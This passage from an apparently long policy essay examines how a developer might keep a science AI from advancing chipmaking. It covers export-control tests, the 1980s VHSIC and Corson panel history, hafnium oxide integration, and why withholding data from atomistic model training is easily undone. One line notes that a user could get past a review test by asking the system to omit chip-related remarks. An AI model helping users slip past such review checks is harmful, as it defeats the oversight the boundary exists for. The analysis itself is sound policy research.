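The exemption makes sense for export controls because they are meant to keep technology from particular countries, and a licence requirement can't do that once the information is public. But if a boundary is meant to slow AI progress everywhere, publishing a new result would defeat it more thoroughly than sending the result to one company. A rule-writer should therefore exempt results that were already public before the AI system produced them, since anyone can look them up, but shouldn't exempt a new result just because somebody plans to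 publish it. It is harder to decide whether to exempt basic research, and a US panel proposed criteria for that in 1982.

### A thin film that conducts unusually well

To see how the tests differ, take an invented result. A company asks an AI system for a transparent electrode for an ultraviolet sensor. The system proposes a metal compound, and a laboratory makes a film of it 3 nanometres thick. The film's resistivity, ρ, is 30 microohm-centimetres, while a copper film of the same thickness has 80. The resistance of a square piece of film is

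R = ρ / t

where t is the thickness. That gives 100 ohms for the new film and about 270 ohms for copper.

*Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal* (2024) reports that the resistivity of niobium phosphide films falls as they get thinner, down to about 1.5 nanometres. The resistivity of plain niobium films rose sharply as they got thinner over the same range. The researchers attribute the difference to current flowing along the surface of the niobium phosphide, which carries a larger share in a thinner film.

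The subject test would pass the invented film because the report describes a sensor. If the report also described the film as promising for chip wiring, as the niobium phosphide paper does with its films, a reviewer would flag it. A user could get round the test by asking the system to leave such remarks out.

The intended-use test would pass the film too, and would be right about the intention. The company really does want a sensor.

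A threshold could catch a conductor that conducts better than copper at thicknesses below 5 nanometres, if the rule-writer had thought to include one for that property. The same threshold would also flag films that are useless to chipmakers because they fall apart at the temperatures chip wiring has to withstand during manufacture.

The added-contribution test compares a result with what chipmakers can do now. If copper still conducts better at the widths they currently use, the film adds nothing yet. If they want wires only a few nanometres across, the film could let them build something they can't build with copper. In that case the film's composition and growth conditions are like D and E, and the standard methods for depositing it and measuring its resistance are like A, B and C.

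This is the most informative of the four answers, but it would still restrict the sensor company. Sensors and chips both need low resistance in a very thin layer, so the sensor company needs the same composition and growth conditions as a chipmaker. The developer therefore cannot release the information for sensors without also helping chipmakers. It must either follow the General Technology Note and withhold the film from everyone without special approval, or accept that some help will reach chipmakers.

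### Discoveries that nobody has listed

The main objection to borrowing the legal test is that somebody must already have named the product and set the threshold. In the 400 MHz example, product X is on the list before anyone asks about D and E. A discovery may improve something nobody thought to list, or lead to a new kind of product. The first transistors handled less power than vacuum tubes and worked at lower frequencies, so a control on whatever was "required" for the best vacuum tubes would not have covered them.

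The best reply is that a list can describe a function or a structure instead of a number. BIS states that the "characteristics" and "functions" in its definition of "required" apply to entries without technical parameters. For example, one entry covers aircraft specially designed for military use and gives no performance level, so any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts as "required", however minor.

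BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) controls the technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side and so controls the current better than a gate on top. The rule covers the recipe for each process step and sets no minimum speed or density. It leaves out circuit layouts and the vertical version of the structure found in some storage chips. A developer could follow this model by restricting results specific to "a conductor that carries signals between transistors with less delay than the best one in use". This restriction would cover the thin film without naming its composition or choosing a resistivity in advance.

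Governments can also add entries to their control lists as technologies appear. The European Union updates its list every year, and in November 2025 it added a "500" series for emerging technologies that the international control groups had not agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) warns that the new entries may subject some research and development to export controls for the first time.

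The reply works for new materials that do a familiar job, but less well for new ways of computing, because somebody still has to recognise what a discovery could do. That recognition can come late, as it did with the gate-all-around rule in 2024, two years after Samsung began making such chips commercially. Annual updates are also slow compared with how quickly an agent can propose materials. A developer could write a catch-all entry for anything that performs logic or stores data better than existing devices, but reviewers would have to judge devices that nobody has built, and experts did badly at that kind of judgement with atomic layer deposition.

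### Where computing chips end

Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what "chips" covers. Cooling, packaging, power electronics and quantum devices all affect computing, but researchers in each area also work on problems outside computing.

Packaging is the easiest category to decide. It joins separate pieces of silicon into one component, and AI processors depend on it because they sit next to stacks of memory. BIS calculates a stack's memory density by dividing its total capacity by the area it covers. Four layers with 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre each would therefore count as 0.4, twice the threshold of 0.2, although each layer alone is below it. The boundary should cover materials and methods for joining and stacking silicon, because packaging is a major way of making chips faster.

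Cooling results are harder to classify. A layer that draws heat out of a processor may let it run faster, while a better cooling liquid may cut a data centre's electricity bill without changing the chip. A reasonable rule would count materials that go inside the chip package and exclude pumps, liquids and building systems. Some heat-conducting materials are also useful in batteries, so this rule would still block some battery research.

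Power electronics convert and switch electricity in solar installations, electric cars and the supplies that feed AI servers. Converge Digest reports that the United States controls gallium oxide and diamond substrates, two materials with very wide band gaps. Copying that control would block a good deal of energy research for a limited gain, because if a server loses 10% of its electricity in power conversion, even a perfect converter can save only that 10%. A sensible rule would not count power electronics as compute-relevant, except for converters built into a processor's package. Results on diamond as a heat-conducting layer would still need checking.

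Whether a quantum-device result counts as compute-relevant depends on why the boundary exists. Developers train AI on conventional chips, so a better quantum computer would not directly make training cheaper. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls quantum computers for national security reasons, starting at 34 working quantum bits with sufficiently low error rates. It also controls refrigerators that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin. Smaller refrigerators mostly serve basic research and the largest serve quantum computing, but BIS concedes that the distinction "is not clear-cut".

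A developer concerned only with AI could leave out quantum processors and review that decision if they became useful for training. The conventional chips that control them need more care. BIS lists logic and memory chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below, because engineers want to place them beside the quantum processor. These chips use ordinary transistor technology, so a method that makes their transistors switch with less energy might also work in a warmer chip. Such results should go through the same test as any other transistor research.

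## Drawing the line between basic research and chip engineering

The thin film in the sensor example was hard to classify because the sensor company and a chipmaker needed the same information. A rule-writer could avoid many such cases by restricting only a later stage of development. The AI system could then study any material and release what it found, but it could not design transistors or memory cells, develop the steps for making them, or do process integration. The line often falls in a similar place under BIS's "required" test.

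This line works only if reviewers can tell science from chip engineering and a published finding is still far from a working chip. The US Defense Department tried to make this distinction in a chip programme in the 1980s.

### The Pentagon's chip programme

The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme began in March 1980, when military electronics lagged commercial chips by ten years or more. It spent about $918 million in ten years, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). Congress wanted the results kept under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern weapons exports, although most chips came under the less strict rules for commercial exports. Congress had never before specified export controls for a technology still in development.

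On 12 December 1980 the programme's director, Larry Sumney, sent a memorandum to its contractors. Physics Today reported in June 1981 that most of it dealt with the need to review papers on "process or utilization technology" before publication. Sumney generally exempted basic research from control but preferred that only US citizens take part in it. That year, a third of first-year physics graduate students in the United States were foreigners.

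The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California replied on 27 February 1981. Their letter, which appears in the National Academies' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982), criticised the assumption that officials could distinguish basic research from device design, fabrication techniques, process equipment and software. They wrote that there was "no such easy separation" in any engineering curriculum meant to serve industry, and that graduates with no hands-on experience of these subjects would be of little use to employers. They thought the only realistic way to contain VHSIC research was to classify all of it, which would drive it out of the universities.

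Sumney told Physics Today that the memorandum did not really threaten universities, because all their VHSIC work so far counted as basic research. He and the presidents could both have been right. An official can often tell whether a contract is meant to produce a manufacturing process, but it is much harder to teach semiconductor engineering without teaching people to make chips. For an AI system, the presidents' objection therefore applies more to what the system learns than to which results it releases.

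### Restricting recipes

The protest led the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to set up a task force under the former defence official William Perry. The board's *Optimal Planning and Execution of DOD VLSI Activities* (1982) proposed controls on "recipes", meaning hardware or software procedures that improve how people design and make chips. It recommended no controls on the results of basic university research.

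The strictest controls on recipes covered those that nobody could work out by analysing a finished chip. Anyone who buys a chip can cut it open and identify many of its layers. The temperatures, gas flows and order of steps used to make those layers are harder to recover, so withholding those details protects more.

The task force wanted officials to put each project in one of four categories before awarding the contract:

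- Research that will not produce controllable technology. No restrictions.
- Research that might produce it. No restrictions during the research, but the contractor agrees to let an official review its publications.
- Research and development that will produce it. Export controls apply.
- Work on technology with only a defence use. The government classifies it as appropriate.

An AI developer could use the second category for projects whose outcome is uncertain. The system would work freely, and a reviewer would check the results only because they might include a recipe. Perry's group admitted that its scheme carried risks but thought it riskier to cut talented researchers off from the programme.

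### The Corson panel's four criteria

The dispute soon spread beyond VHSIC. In August 1982 the Pentagon blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego, giving many of the researchers less than ten days' notice (Wallerstein, 1982, *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*). By then a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, was finishing a study of the whole problem.

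The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology but very little of it through universities or open science. It divided university research into three categories. By far the largest should stay open, some clearly needed to be secret, and a small gray area lay between them. The panel opposed any restriction on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

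- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civil and military uses and involves process or production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other friendly countries that could supply it have equally secure controls.

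The panel's example of a gray area was work on large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research might merge directly into process technology. Even there, the panel would have allowed only mild restrictions. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from a project it funded, and it could ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, though the university could publish anyway.

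Adapting these criteria to an AI would mean replacing "military" with "chip-related" and the Soviet Union with chipmakers in general. The predicted band gap of a new crystal would then fail the first and third criteria, so the developer could release it. A tested recipe for depositing a metal gate would meet the first three.

The mild restrictions reflected the view, explained by Corson in *What price security?*, that the danger lay in a visitor's long immersion in a research project, not in casual observation of equipment or data. This is less reassuring for an AI system. People pick up much of a project's know-how by practice and never write it down, but Pires and colleagues' agent writes out its synthesis plans, so some of what used to require immersion can now be shared in a file.

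The panel harshly criticized the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which it found useless for guiding controls on scientific communication. The list grew out of a 1976 task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, which wanted to control design and manufacturing know-how instead of products. In 1979 Congress ordered the Pentagon to draw up the list, and by 1982 it was about 700 pages long and partly secret. *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) adds that the classified version had 10,000 pages of supporting documents and the public version was 243 pages long. It also quotes a congressional analyst who found it difficult to identify any technology without military relevance.

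A list of every material property that matters to chips would have the same problem. The panel's remedy was a drastically shorter list of truly critical technologies. A developer would also have to publish its list, or users could not tell in advance what was off limits. But a published list could also guide rivals. Western governments kept their joint export-control lists secret partly because they feared showing the Soviet Union where to focus its research.

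Fogleman and Viator doubt that a better list would be enough. They argue that nobody can usefully separate science from technology in the gray areas, and that the Pentagon's attempts to do so caused much of its friction with scientists. Their argument is a good reason to expect disputes in semiconductor research, but the panel thought there were few gray areas.

### From the 1985 directive to current policy

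President Reagan set the general policy on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive protects federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly". The definition excludes industrial development, design and production. Unless a US statute provides for other restrictions, the government can control fundamental research for national security only by classifying it, and agencies must consider classification before they award the money.

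Reagan's officials avoided having to define basic research by relying on what scientists normally publish. This works for universities because they have settled publishing habits. An AI developer decides for itself what its system will release, so the same test would let it put almost anything on either side of the line.

The VHSIC programme meanwhile had the dispute that the five presidents had predicted. In 1984 the Pentagon's policy office wanted to classify the entire programme. The companies objected, as did the Pentagon's research office, which said classification would sharply raise costs. A 1986 compromise imposed controls on unclassified information much like those for secrets, but few contracts followed it. The VHSIC Program Office also released parts of the work one at a time, including VHDL, a language for describing chip designs that became an international standard. By 1990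 the office saw no need for special controls, because the technology had spread through American industry and comparable technology was available in Europe and the western Pacific.

The directive has long outlasted the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) finds that its framework largely persists and that current policy for fundamental research mainly addresses researchers' relationships and behaviour, not the information they produce. In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, warned the National Science Foundation (NSF) against labelling broad fields as sensitive. It recommended judging each project by its possible application, the maturity of the technology and the project's "direct and predictable" effect on national security, according to Axios' *A new world for science research security* (2024).

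The rules on who can take part in research have since become stricter. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for a ban on fundamental-research funding for high-risk organisations, including listed Chinese military companies, and for automated vetting of research proposals. In October 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The NSF has proposed its own limits on international partnerships, which research organisations warn could discourage useful collaborations (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*). Such restrictions can keep a particular company out of a project, but they don't stop chipmakers from reading the published findings.

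### Hafnium oxide's route into chips

If the science stays open, the protection has to come from the work it takes to turn a finding into a product. Hafnium oxide is a good test case because its history is well documented and it went into nearly every advanced processor.

| Year | What happened | Side of the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | Researchers at Penn State publish calculations of which oxides could be stable against silicon at 1,000 kelvin. Hafnium oxide is among those they cannot rule out. | Science |
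| 1999 | A University of Texas group reports very thin hafnium oxide insulators on silicon with low leakage. | Gray area |
| 2003 | Intel announces transistors that combine a high-κ insulator with metal gates and aims for production in 2007. | Chip engineering |
| 2007 | Intel sells the first processors with hafnium-based insulators. | Chip engineering |

Chips with hafnium oxide reached the shops eleven years after the calculations and eight years after the Texas films. Most of the difficulty was in making the insulator work with the rest of the transistor. Transistors with hafnium oxide under the usual silicon gate switched on at the wrong voltage, and vibrations in the oxide slowed the electrons in the channel. Metal gates helped with both problems, but engineers then had to find suitable metals and protect them from heat, which is why Intel deposited the metal last.

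The work probably could have been done in less than eleven years. Chipmakers had little reason to hurry in the late 1990s because silicon dioxide still worked well enough. Once Intel had working transistors and a deadline, it took only four years to go from its announcement to production.

Zirconium oxide has similar electrical properties to hafnium oxide and at first looked at least as good. The 1996 calculations supported it more strongly, concluding that it would be stable against silicon. But factories of the time put a silicon gate on top of the insulator and then heated the wafer to about 1,000 °C. Under those conditions zirconium oxide could react with the silicon to form a conducting compound, which ruined the insulator. In 2002 researchers from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Motorola reported that the boundary between zirconium oxide and silicon was unstable in this way,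 while hafnium oxide's was stable.

Transistor makers rejected zirconium oxide, but chipmakers found a use for it in the capacitors of memory chips, where it sits between metal electrodes and the later manufacturing steps are cooler. A reviewer who had released a zirconium oxide recipe because of that rejection would have helped memory makers. A material that fails in one manufacturing sequence may work in another, and engineers can use a record of why it failed to decide where else to try it.

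### What integration adds

A film that has the right properties in a laboratory must still fit into the full manufacturing sequence.

Heat is often the first obstacle. A partly built chip can tolerate only a limited amount of heating, called its thermal budget. Dopant atoms spread through hot silicon over a distance of roughly √(Dt), where t is the time and D is a diffusion coefficient that rises exponentially with temperature. In ten seconds at 1,000 °C, boron spreads about 4 nanometres. At 1,100 °C it spreads about 12, enough to spoil a transistor with a channel about 20 nanometres long. Once the copper wiring is in place, the limit falls to about 400 °C. A film that needs 600 °C to reach its best properties has to go in before the wiring and then withstand the hotter steps that follow.

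A new element can also contaminate the factory. Some metals, such as copper, create harmful defects in silicon. For critical steps, factories have aimed to keep these metals below about 10¹⁰ atoms per square centimetre, or roughly one for every 70,000 silicon atoms at the surface. A machine that has handled the new material may leave traces of it on every later wafer, so the factory may have to reserve machines for that material. University laboratories rarely have to prove that their films meet these limits.

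Then the process has to work almost every time. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of working chips is about

Y = exp(−Aλ)

where A is the chip's area and λ is the number of fatal defects per unit area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips work. If a new material adds another 0.1, only 20% do, and each working chip costs more than twice as much to make. A solar cell with the same few extra defects would usually lose a little efficiency and still be worth selling.

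Finally, the chip has to keep working for years. Engineers can't wait that long, so they run test chips hot to make them age faster. For a failure process with activation energy E_a, the speed-up is

exp[(E_a / k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a test can simulate ten years of use in about 47 days. Higher temperatures or voltages shorten the test further, but they can cause failures that would never occur in normal use. If the chips fail, the engineers change the process and start again.

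All this work produces many results that are specific to chips. A report on how a hafnium oxide film behaves after a particular sequence of anneals is much easier for a reviewer to recognise as chip work than a band gap that is relevant to computing.

### Whether AI will shorten the path

AI has already made the search for candidates much faster, as with the solar absorber from Pires and colleagues' agent. If a search takes days instead of years, its findings reach the integration stage sooner.

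Evidence from manufacturing processes matters more for this line. In 2025 researchers at the University of Chicago described a robotic system that deposited silver films, measured them and adjusted its own settings. It reached a requested optical property in 2.3 attempts on average. In a contest that the equipment maker Lam Research published in 2023, engineers and algorithms competed to develop a simulated etching step at the lowest cost. The best approach, in which an expert started and an algorithm finished, cost half as much as the expert working alone. Both experiments covered a single step and did not test how hundreds of steps affect one another, but each step that AI can tune reliably leaves engineers with less to do.

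Some of the remaining time is physical. An advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory, and the ageing tests come on top. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new material needs one year of searching, 20 successive passes through the factory and half a year of final tests. With three months for each pass, the total is

1 + 20 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 6.5 years

If AI cuts the search time to almost nothing, the total falls only to 5.5 years. If it also predicts the results well enough to reduce the 20 passes to 8, the total falls to 2.5 years. The actual figures will differ, because real engineers run many experiments in parallel and often test only part of the sequence. Still, the big time saving comes from needing fewer passes. Reducing the number of passes is process integration, which the science AI would not be allowed to work on under this line.

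The weakness of this line is that a chipmaker can use its own AI models to integrate a published finding into its chips, whatever the developer of the science AI has promised. The line therefore protects less as the industry's AI improves, even if nobody crosses it.

Recent chips do not yet show the path from research to production getting much shorter. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of gate-all-around transistors in late 2025, eight years after IBM and its partners presented a test chip with a similar design. Samsung had taken five years to reach production. But most of that work predates current AI systems, so it is weak evidence about how long a material discovered in 2027 would take.

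The developer could respond by applying the Corson panel's first criterion, the time from science to application. The panel put microelectronics in the gray area because that time was short. If AI shortens it for new semiconductors or wiring metals, more findings about them will meet the criterion, and the developer should start reviewing those findings before release. The boundary would have to move towards basic science as integration gets faster, so someone would have to measure the speed of integration.

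### Slowing a rival and slowing everyone

American officials in the 1980s wanted to keep better chips from the Soviet Union, not to stop their development, and much of the Corson panel's case for openness depends on that goal. The panel accepted that new findings would reach the Soviet Union because American companies could turn them into products faster, an approach it called "security by accomplishment". Someone who wants to slow computing everywhere can't rely on this argument, because they would want American companies to move more slowly too.

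The fourth criterion also changes, from which country holds a finding to whether somebody else would soon make the same discovery. The country doesn't matter if chipmakers anywhere could use the finding. If another laboratory's AI would find the same wiring metal within six months, withholding it delays chipmakers by at most six months and delays sensor or battery researchers by just as long.

The panel's most reassuring evidence doesn't apply here either. The panel found that open university research had contributed very little to the transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but that doesn't show how much the same research improved American chips. The government was paying universities to work on VHSIC because it expected them to improve chips.

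## Restricting the training data of atomistic models

The training data of an atomistic model consist of arrangements of atoms with their energies and forces. A reviewer can often tell from a research report whether it describes science or chip engineering, but these data contain much less information for making that judgment. A developer who restricts the data to keep the model from improving chips has to decide which arrangements to leave out.

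### What an atomistic model learns

Training starts with a large collection of configurations, each a list of atoms and their positions. For each configuration, a DFT calculation gives the total energy, the force on every atom and usually the stress, which measures how strongly the material pushes or pulls to change the size and shape of its cell. The network learns to reproduce these numbers.

The network works atom by atom. It takes the neighbours within a cutoff distance, often 5 or 6 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), and computes an energy for the atom from which elements are nearby and where they are. The sum of these atomic energies is the predicted total energy, and its derivatives give the forces. A loss function then measures the error. For one configuration of N atoms, a typical loss is

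L = |Ê − E| / N + (1/N) Σ |F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ|

where E is the DFT energy, Fᵢ is the DFT force on atom i, and hats mark the network's predictions. Developers usually add a term for stress. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to make L smaller and repeats this over millions of configurations.

Nothing in L depends on what a material is used for. The training data never include a material's applications, unlike the text used to train language models, which often mentions them. An oxygen atom between two silicon atoms experiences much the same forces in the glass of a solar panel as in the insulator of a transistor, so training on one also improves predictions for the other.

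### One model for batteries and etching

*Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Kim, You et al., 2025) describes SevenNet-Omni, a universal atomistic model trained on 15 open databases, none of them specifically about chips. Of the databases' roughly 242 million configurations, 48% are inorganic crystals, 34% are molecules, 16% are catalyst surfaces, and nearly 2% are metal-organic frameworks, which are porous solids used to capture gases.

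The databases used different versions of DFT, so the researchers gave the network a large set of parameters shared by all versions and a small set specific to each. They penalised large values in the specific sets, which pushed the network to store what it learned about bonding in the shared parameters. This helped it apply what it learned from one kind of material to another. A model trained only on crystals made large errors on molecules. Adding a database of molecules to the training data reduced these errors, and recalculating 0.1% of the molecules with the crystal database's version of DFT reduced them further.

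Chips were one reason for building SevenNet-Omni, and two of the researchers were affiliated with Samsung Electronics. In atomic layer deposition, molecules react with a solid surface, so a simulation has to be accurate for both. The team tested the model on molecules that chipmakers use to control where a film grows on silicon dioxide and silicon nitride. They also tested it on solar-cell perovskites and on catalyst metals, where the error in binding energies was about 0.06 eV. A developer can't remove the data needed to simulate deposition without removing data needed to simulate batteries, catalysts and solar cells.

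Oh, You and colleagues (2026) then distilled SevenNet-Omni into a smaller model, SevenNet-Nano, in *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation*. They used SevenNet-Omni to recalculate the energies and forces in its own training databases and trained SevenNet-Nano to reproduce them. SevenNet-Nano has about 105,000 parameters, compared with SevenNet-Omni's 26 million, and runs roughly 10 to 20 times faster on systems of more than 10,000 atoms.

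The most demanding test was plasma etching, which chipmakers use to carve patterns into a film. Reactive fragments, here CF₂ and CF₃, strike the surface with energies of up to hundreds of electronvolts and carry away silicon and oxygen. On impact, atoms come closer together than they do in an ordinary crystal. The table compares the two models with SevenNet-0, an older model trained on a single database of crystals. R² measures how well predictions match the reference values. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

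| Test | SevenNet-0 | SevenNet-Omni | SevenNet-Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium diffusion in 16 solid battery electrolytes, average error against DFT | 33.8% | 15.4% | Slightly above SevenNet-Omni's |
| Density of 20 battery solvents, average error against experiment | 9.5% | 6% | Similar trends to SevenNet-Omni's |
| Energy of close collisions, R² against DFT | Unphysical below about 0.8 ångströms | 0.945 | Above 0.87 |
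| Plasma etching of silicon dioxide | Simulations fail | Material removed rises with the square root of impact energy, as in experiments | Same trend, slightly too low at high energies |

SevenNet-Nano ran all of these simulations without fine-tuning, but some results needed fine-tuning to be accurate. One version was off by 84.6% on lithium diffusion in the electrolyte Li₉S₃N. Fine-tuning on about 7,500 configurations cut the error to 22.4%, and a tenth of that data also gave satisfactory results. The fine-tuning for etching used 17,392 configurations mixed with some of the original training data. Without the original data, the model no longer reproduced how atoms repel each other at close range, and it produced unphysical structures. The fine-tuned model matched SevenNet-Omni's etching results. SevenNet-Omni supplied the energies and forces for all this extra data, so the fine-tuning needed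 no new DFT calculations.

### Leaving out extreme configurations

Oh and colleagues trace the ability to simulate etching to OMat24, a general dataset of inorganic materials that includes configurations with atoms squeezed very close together. SevenNet-0's training data lacked such configurations. A developer could therefore make a model much worse at simulating etching by leaving out configurations far from equilibrium, without removing any element or compound.

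This restriction would hurt battery research too. Lithium ions have to squeeze between other atoms as they move, and models trained only on configurations near equilibrium tend to underestimate the energy this takes. SevenNet-0 therefore overestimated lithium diffusion by 26% on average, compared with 9% for SevenNet-Omni. Some of that difference may be due to the amount of training data, since SevenNet-Omni had over a hundred times as much.

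The restriction would also be easy to undo for at least some chipmaking steps. In *Atomic-Scale Mechanisms of SiO2 Plasma-Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied how silicon dioxide films grow from a plasma, a process used for both chips and displays. The team, which included researchers from Samsung Display, started with SevenNet-0, which was already accurate for amorphous silicon dioxide even though its training data included no amorphous materials. The model was less accurate for some of the surfaces that form during growth, its energy for single oxygen atoms was off by 0.26 eV, and it predicted the wrong shape for one incoming molecule.

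The researchers ran deposition simulations with the model, picked out configurations where its errors were large, recalculated them with DFT and fine-tuned the model on the results. After three rounds they had 1,579 configurations, about a thousandth of the number in SevenNet-0's original training data. The average errors had fallen to 0.0015 eV per atom for energies and 0.05 eV per ångström for forces, small enough for the model to simulate the growth of whole films.

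### Semiconductor interfaces

A second case tests more directly whether a general model can replace specialised calculations. In *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) screened 128 pretrained models from 22 families and chose EquiformerV3, which had the lowest force error on a sample of 2,000 semiconductor configurations. Its developers had trained it on OMat24. Zhou and colleagues used it without fine-tuning it for their materials to calculate energies and forces for training small models.

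For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of small models with the same design on the same configurations, but with energies and forces from DFT. They then simulated heat flow between boron arsenide, which conducts heat very well, and gallium nitride, a material for power and radio transistors. Heat conductance depends on which atoms meet at the boundary. The two sets of models agreed almost exactly when boron was next to nitrogen. With gallium next to arsenic, the distilled models gave a conductance 6.6% lower, about as much as results varied when the researchers trained the same kind of model again.

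For copper joined to diamond, the distilled models predicted a tensile strength that differed by 2.8% from the DFT-trained models' prediction. The team also replaced a tenth of EquiformerV3's energies and forces with DFT results, choosing the configurations on which several pretrained models disagreed most. This did not consistently improve predictions of heat flow or strength.

However, this experiment also relied on SemiCID, a dataset of semiconductors and their interfaces. The 2,000 configurations used to choose the model came from it, as did the 2,848 used to train the small models for boron arsenide and gallium nitride. The experiment shows that a general model can supply the energies and forces, but someone without SemiCID would still have to find suitable configurations.

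General models can also help with that. For silicon carbide joined by a layer of carbon, Zhou and colleagues combined 1,300 existing configurations with 700 new ones, which they generated partly by running simulations with pretrained models. The distilled models predicted heat conductance within 4% of the DFT-trained models' values, both before and after simulated annealing.

NEP89, a fast universal model with the same basic design as some of the small models, did much worse when used directly. It gave a conductance 49% too low for the gallium-arsenic boundary, although it was accurate for the boron-nitrogen one. Without giving a model some specialised training, a researcher could not have known which result to trust.

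### Where general models fail

Universal models are particularly weak on rare events. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators* (Hänseroth, Flötotto and Dreßler, 2026) tested nine of them on seven materials and found that none was accurate enough for all seven. The hardest test was a sulfur atom jumping into a neighbouring gap in molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a candidate for very thin transistor channels and a catalyst for making hydrogen. DFT puts the energy barrier for the jump at about 0.8 eV, and the best universal model underestimated it by about 0.3 eV.

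That is a large error, because the rate of such jumps depends exponentially on the barrier. A barrier 0.3 eV too low makes the jump look about 30 times too frequent at 1,000 kelvin and about 100,000 times too frequent at room temperature. Neither a chip engineer predicting whether a channel will last for years nor a chemist studying how the catalyst ages could rely on the model.

Fine-tuning corrects the error. Hänseroth and colleagues fine-tuned an older universal model on 200 configurations from a DFT simulation. They then ran a simulation with the fine-tuned model, recalculated 200 of the new configurations with DFT, and fine-tuned again. After another round, which brought the total to 600 training configurations, the model reproduced the DFT barrier. Fine-tuning once on 600 configurations from the original simulation did not work, because too few of them showed an atom in the middle of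 a jump.

The first simulation needed a DFT calculation at every step, so the total was more than 600 calculations. When the team instead started with 200 configurations generated by a modern universal model, the first fine-tuned model was already good. Later rounds improved it at first and then made it worse, so somebody still has to check the results. Across all seven materials, fine-tuning on about 2,000 configurations generated by modern universal models reached the team's target accuracy in roughly two thirds of cases.

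### Withholding specialised data

These results suggest that a developer could set a domain boundary by training on general collections such as OMat24 and leaving out data produced for chipmaking, such as simulations of etching and film growth or collections of semiconductor interfaces. The released model would be less reliable for the reactions and interfaces that chip engineers care about. Energy researchers would lose little, so over-blocking would be low.

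The main difficulty is that a user can make the missing data with the general model itself. Li, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) turned this into a standard procedure in *LightPFP*. They used PFP, a universal model sold by the Japanese company Preferred Networks, to generate configurations of a chosen material and calculate their energies and forces. They then used the results to train a small model that had been pretrained on general data.

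For the battery electrolyte Li₆PS₅Cl, the whole process took 4.5 hours, while collecting a smaller dataset with DFT took about 100 hours. The small model's average force error was 0.053 eV per ångström, compared with 0.044 for one trained on DFT data.

The same procedure produced a model of silicon dioxide being etched by hydrogen fluoride. The first version could not handle fast-moving molecules hitting the surface. The researchers ran etching simulations with it, found configurations where it disagreed with PFP, and added PFP's values for those configurations to the training data. After about 15 rounds, which took roughly 24 hours in total, the small model predicted nearly the same removal rates for silicon and oxygen as PFP. For one surface reaction, it gave a barrier of 0.84 eV, compared with 0.93 eV in published DFT calculations.

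A model made this way inherits the general model's mistakes, but a few better calculations can sometimes correct them. PFP's version of DFT predicts that magnesium oxide melts at about 2,700 kelvin, several hundred degrees too low. Fine-tuning the small model on ten configurations calculated with a more accurate version of DFT raised the predicted melting point to 3,125 kelvin, within the experimental range. Fine-tuning for a sulfur jump in MoS₂ would probably take hundreds of calculations. In either case, a chipmaker with a computing cluster could do the work in days, a small fraction of the time one pass through a factory takes. Withholding specialised data would therefore hardly delay a new chip.

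The procedure requires skill, because users of LightPFP still choose the configurations, the size of the small model and the training settings, and a poor choice can make the result inaccurate or unstable. The need for skill would slow down an inexperienced user more than a chipmaker, and coding agents could make some of these choices.

Withholding factory measurements would give more protection. A general model can calculate the forces on atoms in a film, but not how many chips failed after a particular sequence of manufacturing steps. Atomistic models aren't normally trained on that information, so leaving it out wouldn't make them worse. The developer would also need to keep it out of any other model connected to the system.

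### Leaving out elements and classes of material

A stricter developer could remove whole elements or compounds from the training data. Several studies have left materials out to test how well models handle unfamiliar ones, and their results also show how much deliberate removal would limit a model.

In the largest such study, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests. In one series, they withheld from training every Materials Project compound containing a given element, then used the models to predict the formation energies of those compounds. A formation energy is the energy difference between a compound and the pure elements it contains. A neural network called ALIGNN predicted these energies with an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements.

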